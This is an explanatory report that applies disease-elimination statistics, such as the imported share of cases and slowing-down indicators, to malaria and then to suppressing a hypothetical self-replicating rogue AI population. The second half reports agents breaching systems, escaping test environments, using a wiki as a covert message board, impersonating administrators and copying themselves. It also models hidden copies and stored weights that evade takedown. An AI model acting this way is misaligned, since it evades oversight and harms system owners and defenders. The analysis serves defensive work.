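If a quarter of cases are imported, each imported case leads to three local ones on average, and R is 0.75.

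The worked example comes from Eswatini, then called Swaziland, where many migrant workers returned from Mozambique with malaria. Davenport, in *Researchers call for new evaluation methods to assess malaria programmes*, gives the totals and imported shares in an interview with Churcher. The intervals below follow from the birth–death process, which allows for the way local cases cluster in chains:

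| Year | Cases | Imported | Local | R | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 143 | 51 | 92 | 0.64 | 0.47–0.81 |
| 2011 | 377 | 170 | 207 | 0.55 | 0.46–0.64 |
| 2012 | 229 | 153 | 76 | 0.33 | 0.25–0.42 |

Imported cases more than tripled in 2011, but each one led to slightly fewer local cases than in 2010. Total cases more than doubled, which on its own would suggest that the programme was failing. Churcher concluded that malaria was probably no longer endemic and that the programme had become more effective. The estimates support the first conclusion, but the improvement from 2010 to 2011 is small enough to be chance. The improvement in 2012 is much clearer.

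*Mapping residual transmission for malaria elimination* covers a longer period in the same country, from 2010 to June 2014. The programme investigated 1,524 of 2,129 confirmed cases and classified 870 of those investigated (57%) as imported, which gives an R of 0.43. Even if every uninvestigated case had been local, R would be only 0.59.

The simple formula can't give a value above one, however, because local cases can't exceed all cases. Cauchemez and colleagues specify that it is valid only if R is below one, which is what a malaria programme wants to establish. Suppose R is 1.2 and surveillance detects an imported case and the next two generations of cases. On average, there are 1 + 1.2 + 1.44 = 3.64 cases in total. The imported share is 27%, so the formula gives an R of 0.73 even though the outbreak is still growing.

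Churcher and colleagues therefore require a minimum imported share that depends on the number of cases, so that a programme with few cases is less likely to pass by luck. In the birth–death process at exactly R = 1, half of imported cases infect nobody, so four imported cases in a row would lead to no local cases 6% of the time.

Missed cases don't bias the formula's estimate of R if surveillance is equally likely to find imported and local cases. This is a big advantage over the CV and autocorrelation, which change even when reporting is random. But doctors may be more likely to test someone with a fever who has just returned from abroad. If R is 0.9 and surveillance finds imported cases three times as often as local ones, imported cases make up 25% of detected cases instead of 10%, and the estimated R is 0.75.

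Outbreak investigations can cause the opposite error by finding extra local cases around each detected one. Cauchemez and colleagues avoid this by using only the first case detected in each cluster. In one example, R is 0.7 and surveillance initially detects 1% of cases. The average cluster has 3.3 cases, but the average detected cluster has 18.3, because larger clusters are more likely to be detected. Using only the first detected case corrects for this almost completely when the detection rate is low.

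The method also provides few data when clusters are rare. In 2011, US investigators found six clusters of a new swine influenza variant, and pigs had infected the first detected case in three of them. The estimated R was therefore about 0.5, but the upper limit ranged from 0.8 to above 1, depending on the assumptions.

Smith and colleagues report much lower values of R for countries that had already eliminated malaria. Data from 30 of these countries included 249,250 imported cases and 4,993 local ones, and the average yearly estimate of R was about 0.04. Surveillance there probably misses more than half of imported cases, so the true value could be even lower.

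Local outbreaks can continue even when a country's average reproduction number (R) is below one. *Estimating spatiotemporally varying malaria reproduction numbers in a near elimination setting* reconstructed who probably infected whom in El Salvador. The average R had been below one since 2010, but some cases infected more than one other person, and outbreaks continued. Imported cases also had higher reproduction numbers than local ones. When imported and local cases differ in this way, a country's R depends partly on who its travellers are and where they go.

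All these estimates describe transmission with control measures in place, so even an R of 0.33 would not have shown that Eswatini could stop those measures.

### How slowing-down statistics compare

Few studies have tested slowing-down statistics on a real elimination. *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks* (Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 studies of these statistics in human and animal diseases, found through searches in September 2022. Only ten looked at the end of an outbreak or at elimination. About half of the 37 used at least some real data, and most of those looked at the start of outbreaks.

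In their review, Delecroix and colleagues describe only one real elimination, that of lymphatic filariasis under mass drug treatment. Michael and Madon found that autocorrelation fell before elimination, and Delecroix and colleagues count this as a sign of critical slowing down. In the basic theory, however, autocorrelation rises as R falls toward one. It could fall if treatment shortens infections, if R is already below one and still falling, or if worms have become too rare to find mates. Delecroix and colleagues still recommend autocorrelation as the first choice because its trend is consistent.

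In the review, 36 of the 37 studies found significant signs of slowing before a transition. This is weaker evidence if either a rise or a fall in an indicator can count as a sign. Only one study reported how often the indicators gave false alarms, and according to the review, failed tests may have gone unpublished.

Results from real re-emergence data are more encouraging. According to Delecroix and colleagues, a combination of indicators could have warned of England's 2004 mumps outbreak four years ahead. Hospital records from Kenya showed signals 6 to 24 months before malaria returned. For whooping cough in the United States, the indicators gave warnings in nearly all of the 37 states that had outbreaks, but also in 30–50% of the 12 that did not. They therefore classified about 43 of the 49 states correctly, compared with 37 if an outbreak had been predicted in every state.

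The case studies typically used ten years or more of monthly reports. This is a long record compared with what the other methods need:

| Method | Data needed | Main assumptions | What it can indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing-down statistics | Frequent counts over many return times | R changes slowly and reporting is steady | Whether R is close to one |
| Measles path | At least ten years of annual national counts | The country will follow the path of others | Progress compared with other countries |
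| Distribution across villages | One survey of dozens of villages | Transmission is similar everywhere | Whether infection is rare and spreading in chains, but not reliably its direction |
| Imported share | The source of each case, often for one year | R is below one and surveillance finds both kinds of case equally well | The value of R under present control |

For a malaria programme with a few hundred investigated cases, the share of cases that are imported is a much more useful indicator than autocorrelation. In Eswatini, 143 cases in 2010 were enough to estimate that R was between about 0.5 and 0.8. An autocorrelation estimated from a year of weekly counts would have a standard error of about 0.14, before allowing for missed cases. Autocorrelation also can't show whether R is above or below one, which matters more to the programme than how far R is from one.

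Slowing-down statistics might still help earlier in a campaign, when most infections are local and nobody can trace their sources. The share of cases that are imported could help test the statistics at that stage. Countries approaching malaria elimination already have to report imported and local cases separately to WHO (Velarde-Rodríguez, Van den Bergh and colleagues, 2015, *Origin of malaria cases*). Researchers could select countries where the imported share eventually showed that R was well below one, then check whether autocorrelation in their past monthly case counts rose and then fell as the theory predicts. They could compare these countries with others where control stalled.

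## Whether the signals would show a rogue AI population dying out

A rogue AI population would consist of copies of an AI system that run and copy themselves outside anyone's authorised control. Like a disease programme, defenders suppressing one would want to know whether R is close to one, whether it is below one, and whether any copies are left. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented such a population, or to have tested slowing-down statistics on copies of an AI system. The comparison with disease is therefore an inference from models and experience with ordinary malware.

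### AI agents and self-replication by December 2026

AI agents have already entered systems without authorisation. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code, as Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was online because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counts three major incidents in which agents got out of their test environments. In one, OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board while solving tasks.

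None of this amounts to a self-sustaining population, which would require copies to obtain computers, keep running without their developer's machines, and replace the copies that defenders remove. Sourbut (2026) similarly says in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems have already broken into other people's systems and out of their own, but that full escape remains hypothetical.

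METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the term "rogue replication" for an AI's ability to get and keep the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, and to evade their attempts to shut it down. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it judged that this ability was very unlikely to emerge within six months if progress stayed on trend, partly because copies would have to work reliably while police and fraud investigators looked for them. That period ended in spring 2026, so the judgement doesn't cover current models.

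Tests of separate skills are less reassuring. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering four abilities: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of the developer's systems, copying the model onto new computers, and keeping it running there. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. The five models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly.

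Researchers have also got models to copy themselves when told to. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* describes a study at Fudan University in which one openly available model made a working copy of itself in five of ten trials and another did so in nine. In May 2026, the research group Palisade reported an 81% success rate on separate machines, according to Live in the Future. But each target machine had suitable processors and ran software with a known weakness.

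The experiments most relevant to a self-sustaining population are Anthropic's, from October 2026. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that an Anthropic team ran a 26-billion-parameter model on 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and it produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. In a separate test on a simulated network of eight devices, a larger model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight in four runs out of five. The devices had no password protection, and Anthropic calls the result an upper bound on real-world success. Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die* adds that GLM-5.2 was installing a smaller model on the devices, so even this test didn't show a model spreading copies of itself.

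For now, the models that can manage the whole process are too big for the cheap devices that smaller models can run on. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models under 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence. Anthropic expects small models to close that gap by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Even then, the ability to self-replicate would not be enough on its own to cause an outbreak.

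Outside experts disagree about how seriously to take the rogue AI scenario. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University considers the scenario reasonable to study but says nobody knows how likely it is.

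### Copying, removal and R

In the disease model, each running copy of the AI is an infection and each takedown is a recovery. A takedown is anything that permanently stops a copy, such as cleaning the device it runs on or closing the account that pays for it. R is the average number of lasting copies that one copy makes before defenders remove it, when plenty of machines are free to copy onto. A copying attempt that crashes immediately doesn't count toward R, just as an exposure that infects nobody doesn't count for a disease.

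Suppose that 10,000 machines are vulnerable, and each copy makes new ones at a rate of 0.2 a day when the other machines are free. In the SIS model, R is the copying rate divided by the removal rate, and the return time is one divided by the difference between them:

| Removal rate per day | R | Average life of a copy | Return time | Copies running | CV | Autocorrelation, one week apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
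| 0.1 | 2 | 10 days | 10 days | 5,000 | 1.4% | 0.50 |
| 0.18 | 1.11 | 5.6 days | 50 days | 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.87 |
| 0.196 | 1.02 | 5.1 days | 250 days | 200 | 49% | 0.97 |

The last step raises the removal rate by only 9%, but it makes the return time five times longer. So in principle, defenders could detect that they were close to the threshold without knowing the copying rate.

These rates are illustrative but not arbitrary. Copying at 0.2 a day with no removal doubles the population every three and a half days, and Anthropic expects a replicator on household devices to have "a doubling time of days", according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*. The removal rates resemble those for Mirai, a worm that infects household devices. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that 92% of Mirai infections were gone within 14 days when internet providers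 quarantined the affected customers, compared with 74% when nobody notified them. At a constant removal rate, these figures correspond to 0.18 and 0.096 a day.

At a copying rate of 0.2 a day, quarantine at that speed would cut R from about 2.1 to 1.1. The number of copies would fall by about 80%, which would look like success, but the population would persist.

The signal depends on how defenders lower R, as it did with drugs and reduced contacts. If they leave removal at 0.1 a day and make machines harder to enter until copying falls to 0.102, R is again 1.02. The return time is then about 490 days, almost twice as long as in the table, because each copy survives longer. The slowing would be stronger, but defenders would need a longer record to measure it. Even a return time of 250 days is a problem, since a year of data covers only about one and a half return times.

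### Copies that act together

The formulas for variance and the CV assume that copies start and stop independently. This is a poor assumption for programs that share weights, because they will often respond to the same situation in the same way, and whatever stops one copy may stop all of them.

Takedowns also come in batches, because a hosting company that closes an account removes every copy in it. If copies start and stop in independent groups of 100, the average number running doesn't change, but the variance is 100 times larger. At R = 2, the CV would then be 14% instead of 1.4%. That is higher than the 9.5% expected from independent copies at R = 1.11, so defenders could conclude they were close to the threshold when R was still 2.

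Autocorrelation is more robust because the strength of the noise cancels out of the formula, as long as the groups are independent of one another. Communication between copies could break that condition too. If a shared message led all the copies to stop copying themselves for a month, the whole population would shrink and then recover together. The autocorrelation would rise, as it would in a long wet season, even though the underlying return time had not changed. OpenAI's agents on the German wiki showed that agents can exchange information through a channel nobody set up for them, though they were not a self-copying population.

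Copies might also improve. Banyan Hill describes an experiment in which successive instances of a small model tried to install AI software on unfamiliar hardware, each inheriting notes on what earlier ones had tried. A population that passed on useful notes could raise its copying rate. The closest parallel in disease is a new variant, but a variant usually emerges in one infected person and takes time to displace the others, whereas copies with a shared set of notes could all change within a day. A return time estimated from the past three months would then be out of date.

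Shared weights could also help defenders. A flaw that affects every copy might let them push R from 2 to nearly zero in one operation, which no drug or vaccine is likely to do. Slowing-down statistics would not predict such a sudden drop.

### What limits the number of copies

A disease reaches an endemic equilibrium because infections run short of susceptible people. AI copies might similarly run short of vulnerable devices. The botnet Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, most of them Android TV boxes, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. If every copy needed 15 boxes, as in Anthropic's demonstration, two million devices could hold at most about 133,000 copies.

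Spreading one copy across several devices changes how quickly copies are lost. Suppose that each device has a 1% chance a day of being cleaned, switched off or replaced. A copy that needs all 15 of its devices and has no spares would then be lost at a rate of about 0.15 a day, and with copying at 0.2 a day, R would be only 1.3. Spare devices would make each copy more durable but leave room for fewer copies. Defenders would have to decide whether to count infected devices or working copies, because the two numbers could change differently.

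A population that is still growing has no equilibrium. Chance differences in its size grow along with it instead of fading, so the return-time formula doesn't apply. The formula also doesn't apply if the limit on the population's size keeps moving, for example if copies earn money and rent more computers. Defenders could mistake a slow rise in available resources for a slow recovery from a disturbance.

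The defenders may also have a limit. The table assumes that each copy faces the same risk of removal however many there are, but a takedown team may be able to remove only a certain number a day. With copying at 0.2 a day and 10,000 vulnerable machines, the number of new copies peaks at 500 a day, when half the machines are occupied. A team that removes 480 a day holds the population at about 6,000, and one that removes 495 a day still holds it at 5,500. At 501 a day, removals exceed new copies at every population size, so the population collapses.

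In this version, thousands of copies are still running at the threshold, so there would be plenty of fluctuations to measure. The return time doubles from 25 days at 480 removals a day to 50 days at 495. There is also a breakpoint, as with worms that need to mate. At 495 removals a day, a single operation that cut the population below 4,500 would start a collapse, even if daily removals did not increase. This is the most favourable setting for a leading indicator, because a small extra effort near the threshold makes a large difference and falling numbers alone don't reveal how close the threshold is.

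The collapse continues only if the team can still find nearly 500 copies a day when few are left. If copies become harder to find, the number removed each day will fall with the population, and the outcome will be closer to what the table shows. A real team would probably fall somewhere between these two cases, and defenders would need to know where before they could interpret the signal.

### The speed of suppression

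Botnet takedowns are often sudden. Defenders seize the servers that control the infected machines, or a manufacturer releases an update that fixes the vulnerability they share. Either can take R from well above one to well below it in a day, too fast for any slowing to appear beforehand.

Suppose an operation raises the removal rate from 0.1 to 0.4 a day when 5,000 copies are running. R falls from 2 to 0.5, and the model gives a median of about 39 days until the last copy stops. Counting copies for a week or two would show defenders that the operation had worked. An indicator based on a 90-day moving window would still contain mostly data from before the operation when the population disappeared.

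Even a gradual campaign can move too quickly. If removal rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.2 a day over a year, then about 60 days before R reaches one, the return time is also about 60 days and R is 1.09. After that, the number of copies can't settle before R reaches one. If the same rise takes a month, that point comes 17 days before R reaches one, when R is about 1.4. The table's 250-day return time would therefore be visible only if the campaign stalled with R just above one for years.

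A stall is plausible, though. Anthropic has warned, in a statement quoted by Tom's Guide, that such a replicator would have no central point to shut off. Suppression might then depend on thousands of device owners and internet providers acting separately, which would make it slower and more like a public health campaign.

### Copies that are harder to find

Missed infections weaken the signals even when surveillance misses them at random. Surveillance is unlikely to miss AI copies at random, because takedowns remove the most visible ones first. Over time, a growing share of the remaining copies would be hard to detect, even if none of them tried to hide.

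Suppose a rogue AI population starts with 500 visible copies and 500 hidden ones, and each copy makes new copies of its own kind at a rate of 0.2 a day. Defenders remove visible copies at a rate of 0.3 per copy per day and hidden ones at 0.1. R is then 0.67 for the visible copies and 2 for the hidden ones. After 30 days, about 25 visible copies are left, but there are about 10,000 hidden ones if machines are plentiful.

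A defender who counted only visible copies would see a 95% decline while the total grew tenfold. Slowing-down statistics would not reveal the growth, because the visible copies really are dying out and their fluctuations would reflect that. Silent polio poses a similar problem, but the number of polio infections per paralysed child stays roughly stable, whereas takedowns could themselves change the ratio of hidden to visible copies.

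There is some evidence that agents can disguise their activity. Moody describes agents on the German wiki that posted under an administrator's name, and agents in a UK AI Security Institute evaluation that created false human identities. Neither case involved a population evading removal, but they make it unsafe to assume that defenders would detect a constant share of copies over the months that an autocorrelation estimate requires.

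Defenders could check whether routine detection is missing copies of the AI by inspecting a random sample of machines, including those with no sign of trouble, as health agencies do with blood surveys. If a sample of 10,000 machines contained 20 copies and routine detection had found only two of them, defenders could estimate that it was missing about 90%. Repeating the survey would show whether that share was growing. The surveys would be expensive, and they would work only if the inspection could recognise hidden copies.

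### Stored weights

A pathogen generally has to keep infecting people to survive, but an AI model's weights can stay on a disk indefinitely and be run again later. Finding no running copies would therefore not show that a rogue AI population had died out.

Restarting a copy from storage is closest to importation in the disease models, where an infected traveller arrives in a country without local transmission. If R is 2, a restarted copy has about a 50% chance of founding a new population. If R is 0.9, the chain dies out after an average of ten copies, including the restarted one.

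A period without visible restarts would be weak evidence that no such reserve existed. Suppose defenders consider a reserve as likely as not, and that one would cause a visible restart once a year on average. Two years without a visible restart would then lower the probability of a reserve to about 12%. If restarts came once every ten years on average, the same two years would lower it only to 45%. These figures assume that restarts happen at random. If something in the reserve delayed them until defenders relaxed, their absence would be even weaker evidence.

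The problem is worse for models whose weights are public, such as GLM-5.2, which Anthropic used in its network test. People may hold thousands of lawful copies of such a model. Defenders could not find them all and would have no grounds to delete them. Under the Dahlem definitions, defenders could hope for elimination but not eradication, so they would have to keep their defences in place. Part of Anthropic's advice, as quoted in Tom's Guide, is to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

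If a developer has never released a model, the reserve of stored copies could be much smaller. Investigators might be able to trace where the weights went, and eliminating every stored copy would at least be a meaningful goal. But they would have to confirm this from access logs and seized machines, because the number of running copies doesn't indicate whether unopened files remain.

### The case for using the signals

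Speed is the best argument for trying these methods on AI copies. An untreated malaria infection lasts about 200 days, so 36 generations take nearly 20 years. If an AI copy lasts ten days, 36 generations take about a year. If copying and removal were both 24 times faster than in the table, a return time of 250 days would fall to just over ten, and a year of data would cover about 35 return times instead of one and a half.

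Defenders would probably have better data in other respects too. Network operators can record activity every hour, and automated counts don't depend on a sick person visiting a clinic. Researchers could also run a captured copy on an isolated network and measure how quickly it spreads, which they can't do with measles.

Still, the evidence for very fast copying is limited. The model on the 15 TV boxes would produce fewer than 34,000 tokens in a day, and a coding task can easily use more than that. Copies on data-centre processors would run much faster, but those machines are better guarded and their owners are more likely to notice the copies. Faster copying would also leave defenders less time to act on a warning.

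A partial takedown might be more informative than waiting for random disturbances, because it could help show whether R is above or below one, which autocorrelation can't. In the example with R at 1.11, suppose defenders remove half of the 1,000 copies in one day and change nothing else. The number should rise by about 230 over the next 50 days, with a standard deviation of roughly 90 from chance. A clear rebound would show that R was above one. If the number kept falling even though it was already far below the old equilibrium, R would probably be below one.

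Close to the threshold, random variation hides the rebound. At R = 1.02, removing 100 of the 200 copies should produce a rise of only about 46 in 250 days, with a standard deviation of nearly 100. The test would work at that R with a million vulnerable machines instead of 10,000, because the expected rise would be 100 times larger and the noise only ten times larger, but defenders would still have to wait 250 days.

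The takedown must also leave R unchanged, but a sensible one would lower it by repairing machines. Suppose defenders repaired the 500 machines as they removed the copies. That would leave 9,500 of the original 10,000 vulnerable. New copies balance removals when 9,000 machines are free, so the new equilibrium would be the 500 copies that remain. The count would not rebound, even though R would still be above 1, at 1.06. Defenders could easily mistake the flat count for proof that they had reached the threshold.

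Nobody should leave copies running to improve an experiment, but takedowns will often be incomplete, and recording what happens afterwards takes little effort. It would help to write down, before looking for a rebound, how many copies the operation removed, how many machines it repaired and what rebound to expect at different values of R.

If logs from seized machines record how many lasting copies each one made before removal, defenders can average those counts to estimate R and might not need the indirect statistics. In the birth–death process, 200 machines would give a standard error of about 0.1 near R = 1, and defenders would not need a long record or a steady equilibrium. The main bias is that machines defenders never find may run longer and make more copies, so the true R could be higher. The logs might also record whether each copy was restarted from storage or made by another copy,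 which would let defenders use the imported-share method from malaria.

### What computer worms have shown

Researchers have applied the SIS model to malicious software for decades. In *Directed-Graph Epidemiological Models of Computer Viruses*, Kephart and White (1991) used it to study how a virus spreads across a network of machines that share programs. They concluded that imperfect defences can prevent a virus from spreading widely if its infection rate stays below a critical threshold. A threshold at an R of one is therefore as reasonable for software as for disease.

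Uneven networks can make the threshold hard to locate. Suppose that 99% of machines can each reach ten others and the remaining 1% can each reach 1,000. In the standard approximation for uneven networks, R is proportional to the average of the squared number of connections divided by the average number. That ratio is about 507 here, compared with 20 if every machine had the average number of connections, so the few well-connected machines raise R about 25-fold. Securing them would lower R suddenly, with little warning in the counts, but cleaning thousands of ordinary machines would barely change it.

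Conficker left one of the longest records of a worm in decline. It began spreading among Windows computers in late 2008. Defenders took over the internet addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions, which let them count those machines for years. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found that nearly a million were still infected six years later, although the worm's makers had abandoned it. National centres set up to help people clean their computers had no visible effect. People appeared to clean infected machines even more slowly than they replaced computers running Windows XP.

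Even with R below one, a population can take a long time to die out if removal is slow. Suppose a worm has stopped spreading, so R is zero, but a million infected machines remain in use for another two years on average. The birth–death process gives a median of 28 years until the last one is gone. If the machines were removed at the rate quarantine achieved for Mirai, it would take about 11 weeks.

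The Conficker worm would be a good test for slowing-down statistics. Its infection counts are much more frequent than measles or malaria reports and cover many countries, so researchers could compare places where infection declined at different speeds. They would have to allow for the replacement of old computers, which removed infected machines and left fewer vulnerable ones. Changes in how the worm's traffic reached the counting servers could also look like changes in infection.

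Even a good result would apply only in part to a rogue AI population. Conficker's infected machines kept contacting known addresses, so defenders could monitor them steadily. A population of AI copies with no central point might offer nothing comparable. Conficker also couldn't find a new way into a machine once its owner had fixed the original weakness. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a laboratory prototype that learns as it spreads, and TecnoAndroid's *Worm AI, i test mostrano malware che si adattano come un polpo* explains that such worms, which are still experimental, can look for a different weakness on each device. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes the threat as less novel than it seems. That would make records of older malware more useful, but the new worms' ability to adapt is the main reason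 to doubt it.

### Decisions the signals could inform

Slowing-down statistics could help defenders decide whether to add effort during a long stalemate. If the number of copies has been steady for months and disturbances take longer and longer to fade, a modest increase in takedowns might be enough to push R below one. If disturbances still fade within days, defenders probably need a different approach, such as repairing the weakness that copies use to spread. Both inferences require a stable detection rate and evidence from seized machines or random inspections that the visible copies are typical.

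Defenders might also use the statistics to detect weakening control. If constant takedowns had kept R below one while occasional restarts added new copies, chains of copies would grow longer and fluctuations would slow as R rose toward one. Defenders could then quarantine infected devices faster, before a large outbreak began. In disease simulations, such warnings have been unreliable when cases are few and the comparison is realistic, so an alarm should prompt an investigation rather than an automatic response.

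Slowing-down statistics can't support a decision to stop control measures. They don't measure how many hidden copies are running or reveal anything about stored weights. They also describe R under present defences, which was the problem in Sri Lanka. If an internet provider ended its quarantine because copies had become rare, R would rise, and a single restart could then begin the next outbreak. Before easing any measure, defenders would need to estimate R without it, perhaps by running captured copies on an isolated network that lacks it.
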